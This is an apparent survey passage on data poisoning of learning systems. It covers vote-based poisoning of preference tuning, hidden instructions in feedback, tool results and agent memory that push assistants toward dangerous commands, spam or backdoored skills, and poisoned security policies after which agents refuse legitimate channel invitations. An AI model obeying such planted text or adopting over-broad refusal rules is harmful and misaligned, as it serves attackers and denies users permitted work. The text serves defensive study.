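Preference tuning makes a model more likely to give answers that people liked and less likely to give those they disliked, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. One method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, and another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

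Someone who only votes can't write the answers, so the model has to produce a false statement before an attacker can upvote it. Suppose that the model answers a prompt falsely with probability $p$ and truthfully otherwise. At the start of tuning, an upvote on the false answer raises its log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, and a downvote on the true answer raises them in proportion to $p$. The attacker gets to cast the upvote with probability $p$ and the downvote with probability $1-p$, so the average push per prompt is proportional to

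$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The push is strongest when $p$ is one half, and about a fifth as strong when the model gives the false answer only 5% of the time.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) therefore use prompts that make the model choose roughly at random between a true statement and a false one. Two models with 7 billion parameters produced the false statement in 47% and 68% of trials, and GPT-5 did so in 43%. The attacker then votes for the false statement. These votes directly change only how the model responds to the attacker's prompts, so the attack works only if the change carries over to ordinary questions.

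### What an ordinary user achieved

In their main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained one of the 7-billion-parameter models with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. They first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, including the text of the answers, to find an upper limit on the attack's effect. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers.

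An ordinary user, who controls only prompts and votes, did less well. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Attacker's content | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented entities | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
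| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Facts about invented entities, using DPO | 11% | 5% |

The higher figure for invented entities comes from adding the target question to the attack prompt. Each multiple-choice question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. A result of 51% might therefore mean the model had become unsure of the truth rather than adopted the falsehood.

The open-ended results are a better guide to what users would see. In a preliminary run in which 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model gave the attacker's content in 16% of open-ended answers. Insecure code was much easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already produce both the safe and unsafe versions, and the votes only had to make the unsafe one more likely. The 11% result for DPO is far below the 51% for KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable.

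For false news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. One hundred were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when poisoned examples made up about 1% of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that clean ratings on other subjects do little to counteract the poisoned ones.

The simulation took its "ordinary" ratings from a public dataset, not from people using the same model. Real users who asked about the stock market might downvote false headlines and so counteract the attack. The simulation has no limits on votes per account, no filter for suspicious users and none of the other reward signals that a company like OpenAI uses. It also dilutes the attacker's votes less than a commercial service would. One hundred votes would have been about 0.1% of the 94,428 that Xu and colleagues collected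 in just over three months, which is a tenth of the lowest share in the false-news test.

User votes can change what a small, undefended model states as fact and how it writes code, as well as its tone, but nobody has shown that a single user could do this to a commercial model. A provider can test for such changes by asking each new version open-ended questions on subjects that attracted unusual clusters of votes and comparing the answers with the previous version's.

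### Feedback that lets users write the answer

Coding assistants often learn from more than votes. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) explains that these systems also record whether users accept a suggestion and how they edit it. If the system treats the edited code as a correct answer, an attacker can write the training target. This removes the main restriction on Hillel and colleagues' ordinary user and gives the attacker something close to direct access to the training data.

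Sun and colleagues used malicious feedback to poison two systems that they built from published designs, one through its prompts and the other through its model's weights. The first, which used GPT-3.5, stored users' corrections and included similar ones as examples in later prompts. Instructions hidden in these corrections made the system suggest dangerous commands and display spam to other users. The second kept training its model on feedback, and a few crafted samples planted backdoors that made it suggest vulnerable code, advertisements or malicious libraries.

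An attacker can also learn how a provider filters feedback by submitting several groups of samples, each meeting different constraints, and checking after the next update which groups had an effect. Sun and colleagues found existing defences ineffective. They didn't attack a commercial assistant, so we don't know how well its filters would work.

### Discarding users who often disagree

Xu and colleagues tried to remove malicious or careless ratings. They trained a classifier on part of the ratings and used it to predict the rest, rotating the parts so that every rating got a prediction. If too many of a user's ratings disagreed with the predictions, they discarded that user's feedback.

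This raised the accuracy of the reward model, which predicts whether people will judge a response good or bad, from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 ratings from paid workers instead gave 88.8%, but paid workers also labelled the test data, which favours their ratings in the comparison. These figures don't measure protection against an attacker with a specific target.

The filter can also remove honest users with unusual views. Suppose it removes anyone who disagrees with the classifier on more than half of their ratings, and each user rates five answers. A typical user who disagrees 20% of the time has about a 6% chance of removal, but an honest dissenter who disagrees 40% of the time has a 32% chance. An attacker who mixes each false rating with three ordinary ones also disagrees about 40% of the time, so the filter can't distinguish this attacker from the dissenter.

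Even people with no reason to lie often disagree about whether a message is good. When paid workers judged messages that users had marked as nonsensical, the majority called 53% of them good. Adversarial conversations also contain genuine feedback. Paid workers approved of 81% of the messages that users liked in these conversations, compared with 92% in standard ones.

The filter could even help the attacker. If false votes outnumber honest ones on a narrow subject, as in the earlier spam example, the classifier may learn to match the false votes and count honest users as the ones who disagree.

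### How a correct experience becomes a harmful rule

Agents learn by storing text. A memory system keeps facts, preferences and summaries from earlier sessions and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. A skill is a reusable set of instructions that an agent writes after reviewing its successes and failures. Companies already use such stores. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

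A stored lesson can do harm even if the experience behind it was sound. For example, a travel-booking agent might book a beach holiday and a ski trip without checking the forecast, and storms ruin both. It then stores the lesson that it must check the weather before every booking. When a user later needs a flight to an indoor meeting, the agent makes an unnecessary forecast request, which wastes time and money. The lesson was useful for trips that depend on the weather, but the agent stored it without that condition.

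In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of overgeneralisation into an attack. The attacker sends an agent a few unusual cases through ordinary conversation. Each case contains a problem, a method that suits it, and a warning that not using the method would be disastrous. The agent then reviews its recent experience and writes a harmful rule itself.

The agent draws its conclusion from a small, biased sample. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the attacker's cases in the batch that the agent reviews, and suppose that the method works on all of those cases but on only 5% of ordinary ones. In the batch, its success rate appears to be

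$$\alpha + 0.05\,(1-\alpha)$$

The method seems to work every time when the attacker supplies the whole batch, but its apparent success rate falls to 14.5% when the attacker supplies a tenth of it. In the experiments, too, the attack had little effect when the attacker's share was low and worked best when the attacker supplied the whole batch.

Wang and colleagues sent ten cases to agents running GPT-4o, then tested the agents on 350 maths questions, 350 medical questions and 114 tool-use tasks. The table shows the attack success rate under different conditions.

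| Condition | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, no defence | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Same attack without the threatened disaster | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Agent looks for more varied examples before storing a rule | 37% | 27% | 46% |
| Several agents debate the rule before storing it | 29% | 21% | 31% |

In the simplest agent, maths accuracy fell from 91% to 40%. The threatened disaster caused most of the effect, because it made one very cautious rule seem better than the many others that also fitted the cases. More capable models weren't safer. The attack succeeded on 31% of maths questions with GPT-4o mini and at about twice that rate with GPT-4o.

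Screening for malicious content helped less than checking whether the rule applied more widely. On maths, a prompt filter left the attack's success rate at 59%, and a language model that audited inputs and memories for errors and harm cut it to 40%. The auditor kept the success rates of four other attacks at or below 15%. However, some of the attack's cases are not "locally correct" as described. One medical case proposes the wrong diagnosis and then corrects it, so a stricter check for errors might have caught it.

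The attack also depends on who shares the memory. Wang and colleagues assume that a rule learned from one user affects later, independent sessions. If each user had a separate memory, an attacker who could only chat with the agent would mostly harm their own account.

### Skills built from successes

Checking that a task succeeded doesn't solve the problem either. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) poisons an agent's skills with 15 experiences in which the agent actually completed the task. The attacker picks tasks on which a particular habit helped, adds notes that credit the habit for the success, and draws examples from several kinds of task. The agent then writes a general skill that recommends the habit where it isn't appropriate.

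The attack ran on three benchmarks and two skill-learning systems, Trace2Skill and AutoSkill. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Benchmark | Trace2Skill, 5 experiences | Trace2Skill, 10 | Trace2Skill, 15 | AutoSkill, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 34% | 60% | 71% | 74% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 24% | 74% | 96% | 18% |
| Data-analysis code | 14% | 14% | 37% | 31% |

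The wide range of results suggests that a provider can't infer its own risk from another system's result. The attack also needed more than successful experiences. On the first benchmark under AutoSkill, accuracy was 96% when Zhang, He and colleagues removed the attacker's notes, compared with 24% under the full attack. The attacker therefore needs to choose which experiences the agent learns from and attach notes to them, which an ordinary user may not be able to do. The poisoned experiences passed checks for task success and suspicious wording, but the main experiments tested no other defence.

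An attacker with less access may still succeed. In Lin, Wu and colleagues' *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), the attacker submits only 20 tasks with reference answers and never touches the agent's skills or records. The agent solves the tasks and writes the backdoor into its own skills. Across four skill-learning systems and three datasets, the agent showed the attacker's chosen behaviour on 80% of triggered tasks on average, while accuracy on clean tasks fell by only about 1 percentage point. The attacker had refined the tasks over five rounds on a copy of the system, so keeping the real agent's skills secret gave little protection.

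Lin and colleagues break the attack into four stages, which are also useful for testing. The agent has to write the rule into a skill, load that skill on a later task, follow the rule, and produce the result the attacker intended. A test that records only the final result can miss a poisoned skill that the agent hasn't loaded yet.

### Following one poisoned observation through memory

The attacker may not need an account if the agent reads outside material such as emails. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) add one hidden instruction to a single tool result and track its effects over later sessions. Their benchmark has 155 task sequences covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They compare five open-source memory systems, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

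Before any optimisation, four of the five systems stored some form of the instruction at least 98% of the time, while Mem0 did so 61% of the time. What happened afterwards varied more. A-MEM retrieved the poison on 90% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23% of those cases, so the attack affected

$$0.90 \times 0.23 \approx 21\%$$

of later tasks. Graphiti retrieved it on only 33% of tasks and ended up at 8%.

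The next table gives the share of later tasks affected. For the optimised attack, another language model rewrote the instruction to suit each memory system. In the last column, each memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, and the tasks came from all four areas.

| Memory system | Simple attack | Optimised attack | Memory already full of harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 5% |
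| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 5% |

A test that starts with an empty memory can therefore greatly overstate the risk to an agent that has been in use for a long time. But a low rate per task can still add up over a sequence of tasks. With the full memory, the poison affected 5% of Memora's later tasks, but at least one task in 45% of the sequences.

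An agent that acts on a poisoned instruction in its memory may also record what it did, which copies the instruction into a new entry. In A-MEM, such copies appeared in 40% of the retrievals that contained poison under the simple attack and in 63% under the optimised one. Finding the original entry may therefore not be enough to remove the poison. Yang and colleagues leave tests of defences to future work.

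### Security rules that become too broad

An attacker can cause a defence that learns from attacks to write rules that are too broad. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studies SED, a defence that examines attacks on an agent and writes rules to stop similar ones. The attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an instruction to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. If the agent follows the instruction, SED correctly identifies an attack, but it may then write a rule against adding anyone to any channel.

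Noor and Jiang ran five legitimate membership and invitation tasks ten times each. The agent completed all 50 runs with ordinary SED, but only 18 after a single poisoned episode. Its performance on unrelated tasks didn't change, and the original injection failed in all 60 attempts, so a test of security alone would have missed the problem. The size of the effect can vary, as the success rate after poisoning was 36% in this batch of runs and 52% in a second.

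The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections tested, so SED had no attack to learn from. Five more direct attempts to corrupt SED also failed, including fake evidence of harm and a flood of extra memories. However, SED sometimes misclassified legitimate but sensitive actions as attacks, which can produce an overly strict rule even without an attacker.

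Two changes to how SED writes rules reduced the damage. One gives SED a legitimate example alongside the attack to help it distinguish between them. The other generates eight legitimate requests, checks whether the proposed rule would block them, and narrows the rule if necessary. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks completed.

| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no change | 52% | 44% |
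| With a matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With an automatic check for broad rules | 88% | 60% |

Both changes kept the protection against injection, and neither was clearly better across the two models. Continued normal use also helped, but success recovered to only about 60–65%, and the bad rule stayed in memory. Noor and Jiang found that agents sometimes refused legitimate requests even when the stored rule explicitly allowed them. Operators therefore need to check each new rule's wording and also run legitimate tasks with the rule in place.

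## Screening incoming data and limiting each update

An operator can try to stop poisoned data when it arrives from its source, when the learner examines it, or when it changes the model. Defences at each point also block some learning from legitimate data, and an attacker who knows about them can adjust the attack.

### Limits per source

A cap on how much each account, device or supplier can contribute stops a few sources from dominating the stream without anyone having to identify the poisoned examples, which may look normal, as in the earlier spam-filter example.

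A cap on reports per user discards data from honest people who contribute a lot. Suppose 1,000 honest users send 100 reports a day each and another 99,000 send one each. A cap of one report per user per day discards almost half of their reports. The operator could instead keep every report but give each account the same total weight, which limits influence just as strictly and preserves more variety.

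An attacker can get around a per-account cap by buying or hijacking more accounts, and a cap does nothing when one supplier provides all the data for a task, as in Pawlak and colleagues' blurring attack. Discarding users who often disagree with others is stricter, but it also removes honest dissenters.

### Filters on the example

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analyse four standard filters for a logistic classifier that learns by online gradient descent. Each filter defines an admissible set, and the learner ignores any example outside it. The attacker knows the filter and adds examples to the stream to move the weights to a chosen target.

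Each update adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the weights, so the attacker needs examples that pass the filter and whose $yx$ points towards the target. Suppose one feature separates the classes, with positive examples centred on 2 and negative ones on −2. If the filter accepts only examples within 1 of their class's centre, $yx$ always lies between 1 and 3. Every accepted example then raises the weight, so no amount of poison can reverse the classifier. If the filter accepts examples within 2.5 of the centre, the attacker can repeatedly submit a "positive" example at −0.5, which lowers the weight each time.

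The table gives the general conditions. The threshold $\tau$ sets how far an example may lie from its class's centre.

| Filter | What it accepts | When poisoning is fast | When the target is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Examples up to a set length | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Examples up to a set length, labelled by an independent annotator | The annotator gives the label the attacker needs to arbitrarily small examples along the line to the target | Every accepted $yx$ lies in a convex region that contains no point in the target's direction |
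| Distance to centre | Examples within $\tau$ of their class's centre | $\tau$ is greater than the distance from zero to the nearer centre | Both centres push away from the target, and $\tau$ is too small to get round this |
| Slab | Examples close to their class's centre along the line joining the two centres | The accepted band for either class includes zero | Neither band includes zero, and both push away from the target |

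"Fast" means the attacker needs about $C\log(\lambda/\delta)$ examples to get within distance $\delta$ of target weights of length $\lambda$. Getting ten times closer therefore takes a fixed number of extra examples. For a strict size limit $R$, the constant $C$ grows in proportion to $1/(\eta R)$, so halving the limit roughly doubles the number of examples the attacker needs but never makes the target unreachable.

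The last two filters need centres calculated from clean data that the attacker can't alter. The attacker can shift centres that are updated from the stream, as with the anomaly detectors discussed earlier, but fixed centres will eventually cause the filter to reject honest data that have drifted. The slab also leaves the attacker free to push the weights at right angles to the line between the centres, so the attacker may still do harm even if the target is unreachable.

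Wang and colleagues tested three of the filters on tumour records with 9 features, film reviews with 100, and images of digits and of clothing with 784. They left out the labelling oracle because they had no suitable annotator. The attacker added 80 to 200 examples at the end of a clean stream to try to reverse the classifier. The size limit was the weakest defence. The slab was potentially the strongest, because it could keep 70% to 80% of clean examples while staying in the range where the theory rules out the attack.

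### Why the difficulty of the task matters

An attacker who can reach a target quickly may still do little harm if honest examples quickly repair the model. Wang and colleagues show this with two invented tasks in which the learner uses only a size limit of 1 and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten honest ones.

In the easy task, the input is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. One honest example is enough to determine the rule, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of honest examples. The hard task has 10,000 features, and each honest example has a nonzero value for only one of them. The attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples with a probability above 99%.

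On average, only one in 10,000 honest examples trains a given feature. For every 10,000 honest examples, the attacker sends 1,000 poisoned ones, each of which can push all 10,000 features slightly in the wrong direction.

The results on real data fit this explanation. With 10% of the stream poisoned, error rates over the whole run were lowest for the tumour records and highest for the film reviews, where weak filters let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. The slab worked best on all four datasets. Errors were usually lowest when a filter kept 70% or 90% of honest examples, since stricter filters slowed learning too much. An operator should therefore choose the threshold that gives the fewest total errors, even if another catches more poison.

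### Filters that look for groups

Because backdoor examples share a trigger, they can stand out as a group even when each one looks normal. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses features from a frozen pre-trained network to split each class of a new task into two clusters. The filter normally marks the tighter cluster as suspicious. If the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of the class and the class isn't unusually large, it keeps every example in the class.

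This rule can flag many clean examples, because even an unpoisoned class may split into a tight group and a loose one. Lin and colleagues therefore try to recover flagged examples by correcting labels where they can and returning an example to training if its gradient is consistent with those of clean data. An attacker could vary the trigger so that the poisoned examples no longer form a tight cluster.

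### How many flags are right

Suppose a stream contains a million items, of which 0.1% are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Honest (999,000) | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct. At one minute per flag, a person would need about 180 hours to check them all.

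If the operator discarded every flagged item without checking, the poisoning rate would fall to about 0.01% and only 1% of the honest data would be lost. But false alarms are rarely spread evenly across the honest data. If 20,000 of the honest items are of a new kind and the filter flags 40% of them, they account for 8,000 of the 9,990 false alarms. Discarding them removes much of the data most needed to keep the model up to date.

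The 100 poisoned items that pass may also be enough to affect the model. In Hillel and colleagues' false-news test, 100 poisoned ratings measurably affected a language model, although they made up a larger share of that dataset. An attacker can also test the filter and send more of whatever gets through, so a 90% catch rate measured on old attacks may not last.

### Filters on the effect on the model

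The learner can also screen an example by making a trial update on it and checking whether the loss rises on a trusted set of clean examples. This catches examples that do immediate, general harm, whatever they look like. The check adds computation to every update, and the trusted set has to be kept current as legitimate data changes. The task-vector detector described earlier applies a similar idea to whole tasks.

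A trial update can miss a backdoor, because the trusted examples don't contain the trigger. It can also miss the preparatory steps of accumulative poisoning, which the attacker designs to keep accuracy steady.

In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) propose a test that needs less computation. The learner rejects an example if the current model gives its label a probability below a threshold, which they set at 0.1. The test measures only how unlikely the label is under the current model, not what the update would do, although they present it as a way to exclude points that would harm the model.

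The filter was tested on a classifier of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned to make the model confuse 6s and 9s. Without the filter, the attack raised the error rate between those digits from 12% to 25%. The filter prevented this increase and had no visible downside when there was no attack.

The attacker hadn't adapted to the filter, but the logistic update shows how they could. If the model gives an example's label probability $p$, the size of the update is proportional to $1-p$. An example with $p$ just above 0.1 passes the filter and still produces nearly 90% of the largest possible update. The attacker can start with examples the model is unsure about and work towards those it classifies correctly with high confidence.

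The filter can block all learning from honest data when the correct label changes. Suppose a sender whose mail was always legitimate gets hacked and starts sending spam. The model gives the label "spam" a probability of 2%, so the filter rejects every correct report and the model never learns from them.

### Limits on step size

A learner can also accept an example but limit how far it moves the weights, for instance by clipping the gradient. Suppose clean gradients have length 0.5, poisoned ones have length 10, and 1% of examples are poisoned. Without a limit, the poisoned gradients' total length is about 20% of the clean gradients' total. Clipping every gradient to 0.5 cuts this to about 1% and leaves the clean gradients unchanged.

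A limit of 0.1 shrinks honest and poisoned gradients equally. The poison's share stays at 1%, but the model now learns five times more slowly. Once the limit is below the size of a typical honest gradient, tightening it further only delays the attack, which helps if someone is watching the model and can stop it. In practice, the attacker has more influence than the 1% share suggests, because honest gradients partly cancel out while poisoned ones can all point the same way.

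The attacker can respond to a step limit by sending more examples with ordinary-sized gradients. The limit is therefore most useful against sudden damage, such as that caused by the final batch in accumulative poisoning, and much less useful against a slow attack or a backdoor.

### Combining fast and slow learners

Collinge and colleagues also run two classifiers side by side, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001, and average their outputs:

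$$f = \lambda f_{\text{fast}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{slow}}$$

The system adjusts the weight $\lambda$ to lower the loss on 200 clean validation examples. In a test on handwritten digits, $\lambda$ was at its upper limit of 0.92 before the attack, and the fast classifier dominated. When 17% of the stream was poisoned, $\lambda$ gradually fell to its lower limit of 0.08, and the slow classifier dominated instead. After the attack, the fast classifier recovered and $\lambda$ rose again.

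A low learning rate protects against short attacks. In the running-mean model from earlier, 100 steps of an attack move a learner with a rate of 0.1 almost all the way to its final shift, but move a learner with a rate of 0.0001 only 1% of the way. After 10,000 steps, the slow learner has moved 63% of the way, so a persistent attacker can shift both.

The method depends heavily on the validation set. If honest data drift but the validation examples stay the same, the fast learner's correct adaptation looks like an error, and the system switches to the outdated slow learner. Collinge and colleagues suggest a rolling window of recent examples as an alternative, but an attacker can poison those examples too. A backdoor wouldn't raise the loss on clean examples, so $\lambda$ wouldn't respond to it.

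### Training against the poison

Some defences leave the poison in the stream and try to train the model to resist it. Umer and Polikar, who designed the faint backdoor frame described earlier, propose one in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024). During training, the defender also adds a random, clearly visible pattern, which is meant to overpower the attacker's faint one so that the model classifies even triggered images correctly. The defender doesn't need to find the poisoned examples or know the attacker's target or pattern.

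They report that the method made several replay-based learners considerably more robust on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But it relies on the trigger being faint, so an attacker who uses a visible one may get around it. An adapted version also did little against BadGCL, the graph backdoor described earlier, though that attacker had access to more than the data.

*Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tests adversarial training on a stream of network traffic from internet-connected devices. For each training batch, the learner generates an extra example using the expected kind of attack, then trains on both the batch and the extra example. The table shows results for Streaming Random Patches, a group of decision trees that learn online. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1.

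| Share of labels flipped | F1 without the defence | F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.911 | 0.124 |
| 40% | 0.391 | 0.191 |
| 100% | 0.049 | 0.904 |

Nwokoye and colleagues highlight the 0.904 result, but the defence made the model much worse in the two more realistic conditions. This is probably because the data seem to have only two classes, so flipping a label that the attacker has already flipped corrects it, while flipping a clean label makes it wrong.

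Even the 0.904 isn't impressive, because several undefended models scored 0.914 with an accuracy of 94.2%, which is what a model would get by giving every item the more common label. When every example had random noise in its features, the best defended model scored 0.933, but the same model scored 0.937 without the defence.

*Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) reports that adversarial training, which uses altered images to protect a model against evasion, also makes a continual learner forget more of what it learned from clean data.

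### When poison looks like concept drift

Suppose an online shop receives a sudden run of five-star ratings for an unknown brand. The brand may have become popular, or someone may have rented accounts to promote it. The ratings could be identical in both cases, and a filter that uses only the ratings would then have to accept both or reject both.

Many stream learners use a drift detector, which monitors the model's errors or the data and signals when to replace the model. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes three ways to exploit one. An attacker can trigger a false alarm, so that the system replaces a good model with one trained on poisoned data. The attacker can also slow adaptation by sending examples that contradict a real change, or waste experts' time on examples that look new and informative.

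Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish isolated poisoned examples from a false concept, a group of poisoned examples that together resemble a genuine new pattern. Outlier filters can catch some isolated examples but tend to miss a false concept, because each of its examples looks less unusual alongside the others.

They tested both on 12 streams of 1 to 9.6 million examples. In one test they flipped 5% to 25% of the labels at random, and in the other inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. Even 100 false concepts made up no more than 2.5% of any stream, but accuracy eventually fell below random guessing with each of the five standard detectors.

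The paper's detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and signals drift when the trend in its errors changes. It gives extreme examples less weight, which helped most against isolated poison, and switches off inputs that seem corrupted, which helped most against false concepts. It ranked first on all 12 streams in both tests, and accuracy didn't fall sharply even with 25% of labels flipped. The formula for the paper's summary score measures the share of performance lost, but the tables treat higher values as better, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the advantage.

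These attacks weren't designed to fool the new detector. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that honest drift becomes more common as the stream goes on, while attacks stay small and perhaps periodic. Under that assumption, data from a patient attacker who kept adding accounts would look like honest drift.

In malware detection, looking like drift can help poisoned files get into the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system that sends its most drifted files, usually 500 of them, to human analysts and then retrains on them. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless files, which the analysts correctly label as harmless. These files must look unusual enough to be selected, but later malware with the same trigger must look ordinary enough to avoid selection.

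This kind of selection can greatly increase the attacker's share of the training data. Suppose 200 of 4,000 new files, or 5%, are poisoned. If all 200 are among the 500 selected, they make up 40% of the new training data. The attacker's options are limited, though, because the poisoned files still have to work. In one of the two datasets, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the program or its file format.

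Slow changes are also hard to detect. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted what four simulated robots sensed and monitored the errors of a model that predicted each robot's next observation. The robots weren't learning, so this tests drift detection but not poisoning. Below a certain rate of change the detectors almost never responded, and slightly above it they almost always did. That threshold differed between robots and couldn't be inferred from the prediction model's ordinary accuracy.

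A one-legged hopping robot could fall before any detector responded. At one level of corruption, it fell after an average of 25 steps, while the detectors needed about 50 to respond. Making detectors more sensitive isn't a simple solution, because for another robot they raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no corruption.

No detector flagged corruption that rose and fell in a regular cycle. Hong concludes that this kind of monitoring cannot detect such changes, but the comparison with steady drift is uneven because the same setting produces much larger corruption under steady drift. At 0.01, steady drift would reach 7 by the end of a full run, while the cycle never exceeded 0.01. Size may not fully explain the result, because the detectors also missed cycles that reached 0.5, while the most sensitive settings caught steady drift that would have totalled only about 0.2.

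Drift alarms are also poor evidence of an attack. In Nwokoye and colleagues' experiments, one undefended model triggered 13 alarms when the labels were clean and 13 when 40% of them were flipped. No alarm in the label-flipping tests coincided with a flipped example, but this result is hard to interpret because any alarm on the training stream should have coincided with a flipped example when every training label was flipped.

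An operator who gets an alarm therefore needs evidence from outside the stream. For example, the shop could check whether the accounts that rated the unknown brand had bought its products, and hold back their ratings until it knows.

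## Working out what a defence can guarantee

Testing a defence shows how it copes with the attacks someone has tried. A certificate, or proven guarantee, also covers attacks nobody has thought of, provided they stay within its assumptions. Researchers have proved guarantees for only a few kinds of learner, and each assumes a different limit on the attacker: the share of the stream they control, the number of tasks they poison, the total change they make, or when their poison arrives.

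### A limit on an adaptive attacker

In Bose and colleagues' set-up, each example is poisoned with probability $\varepsilon$. The probability of each possible next model depends only on the current model and the poisoned example the attacker has ready. The sequence of models is therefore a Markov process, which means that the past affects future models only through the current one. An attacker who remembers the whole history has no advantage over one who looks only at the current model.

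Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm done by a model $\theta$. The attacker tries to maximise its long-run average. For any function $\lambda$ of the model, the theorem states that no attacker can raise this average above

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\;\bigl\{\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\,\bigr\}$$

Here $\theta'$ is the model one update after $\theta$, and the maximum covers every possible model and every admissible poisoned example $z$.

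Each model in a long run comes after one update and before the next, so $\lambda(\theta')$ and $\lambda(\theta)$ have the same average, and their averages cancel. The average of the whole expression is therefore the average harm, which can't exceed the expression's maximum.

The running mean from earlier shows how this works. Let the harm be the mean itself, $\ell(\theta) = \theta$, and choose $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$. If honest examples average $\mu$, then

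$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] = \frac{(1-\eta)\theta}{\eta} + \varepsilon z + (1-\varepsilon)\mu = \frac{\theta}{\eta} - \theta + \varepsilon z + (1-\varepsilon)\mu$$

Adding $\theta$ and subtracting $\theta/\eta$ cancels every term in $\theta$, which leaves $\varepsilon z + (1-\varepsilon)\mu$. With $\mu = 0$, $\varepsilon$ = 5% and poison of at most 10, this is at most 0.5, the limit stated earlier, and an attacker reaches it by always sending 10.

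Other choices of $\lambda$ also give valid limits, but they can be useless. If the mean can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, $\lambda = 0$ gives a limit of 10, which the range already guarantees for any attack. Half the right function, $\theta/(2\eta)$, gives 5.25. The function estimates the harm that the current model will cause later, and the limit is tight only if that estimate is accurate.

For harder problems, Bose and colleagues restrict $\lambda$ to quadratic functions and search for the best one by computer. The resulting limit can be slightly higher than the worst harm an attacker can cause. In the same example, suppose the harm is the squared error $\theta^2$, every honest point is 0, and $\eta = 0.01$. The worst attacker causes a long-run average harm of 0.274, while the best quadratic $\lambda$ gives a limit of about 0.296.

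### What the long-run average leaves out

A low long-run average doesn't rule out short periods of severe harm. An average loss of 0.5 could mean a steady loss of 0.5, or a loss of 50 for 1% of the time and zero otherwise.

The average can also be too pessimistic. The earlier filter, which accepts only points within 2 of the running mean, cut the typical shift to about 0.105 when every honest point was 0. But if an extremely unlikely run of poisoned examples ever took the mean past 2, the filter would reject all honest data, and the attacker could then push the mean towards 10. No real system would run long enough for this to happen, but in an unlimited run it eventually does, so the long-run limit is 10, which is worse than with no filter.

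The certificate also assumes a constant poisoning rate, a fixed update rule and honest data that don't drift. To calculate the certificate, an operator needs to know the distribution of the honest data, or at least have data that resemble them.

### Trading accuracy for robustness

A regularizer that pulls the running mean towards zero shows what robustness can cost. With strength $\sigma$, the limit becomes

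$$\frac{\varepsilon z + (1-\varepsilon)\mu}{1+\sigma}$$

At $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, the attacker's limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But if the true mean is 4, the learner settles at 2 even without an attack.

Bose and colleagues choose settings such as $\eta$ and $\sigma$ by minimising the expected loss on clean data plus $\kappa$ times the certificate. A larger $\kappa$ gives more weight to the worst case. They average this sum over similar datasets because the operator doesn't know the future stream. For example, they tuned a digit classifier on pairs such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, then tested it on 1 and 7.

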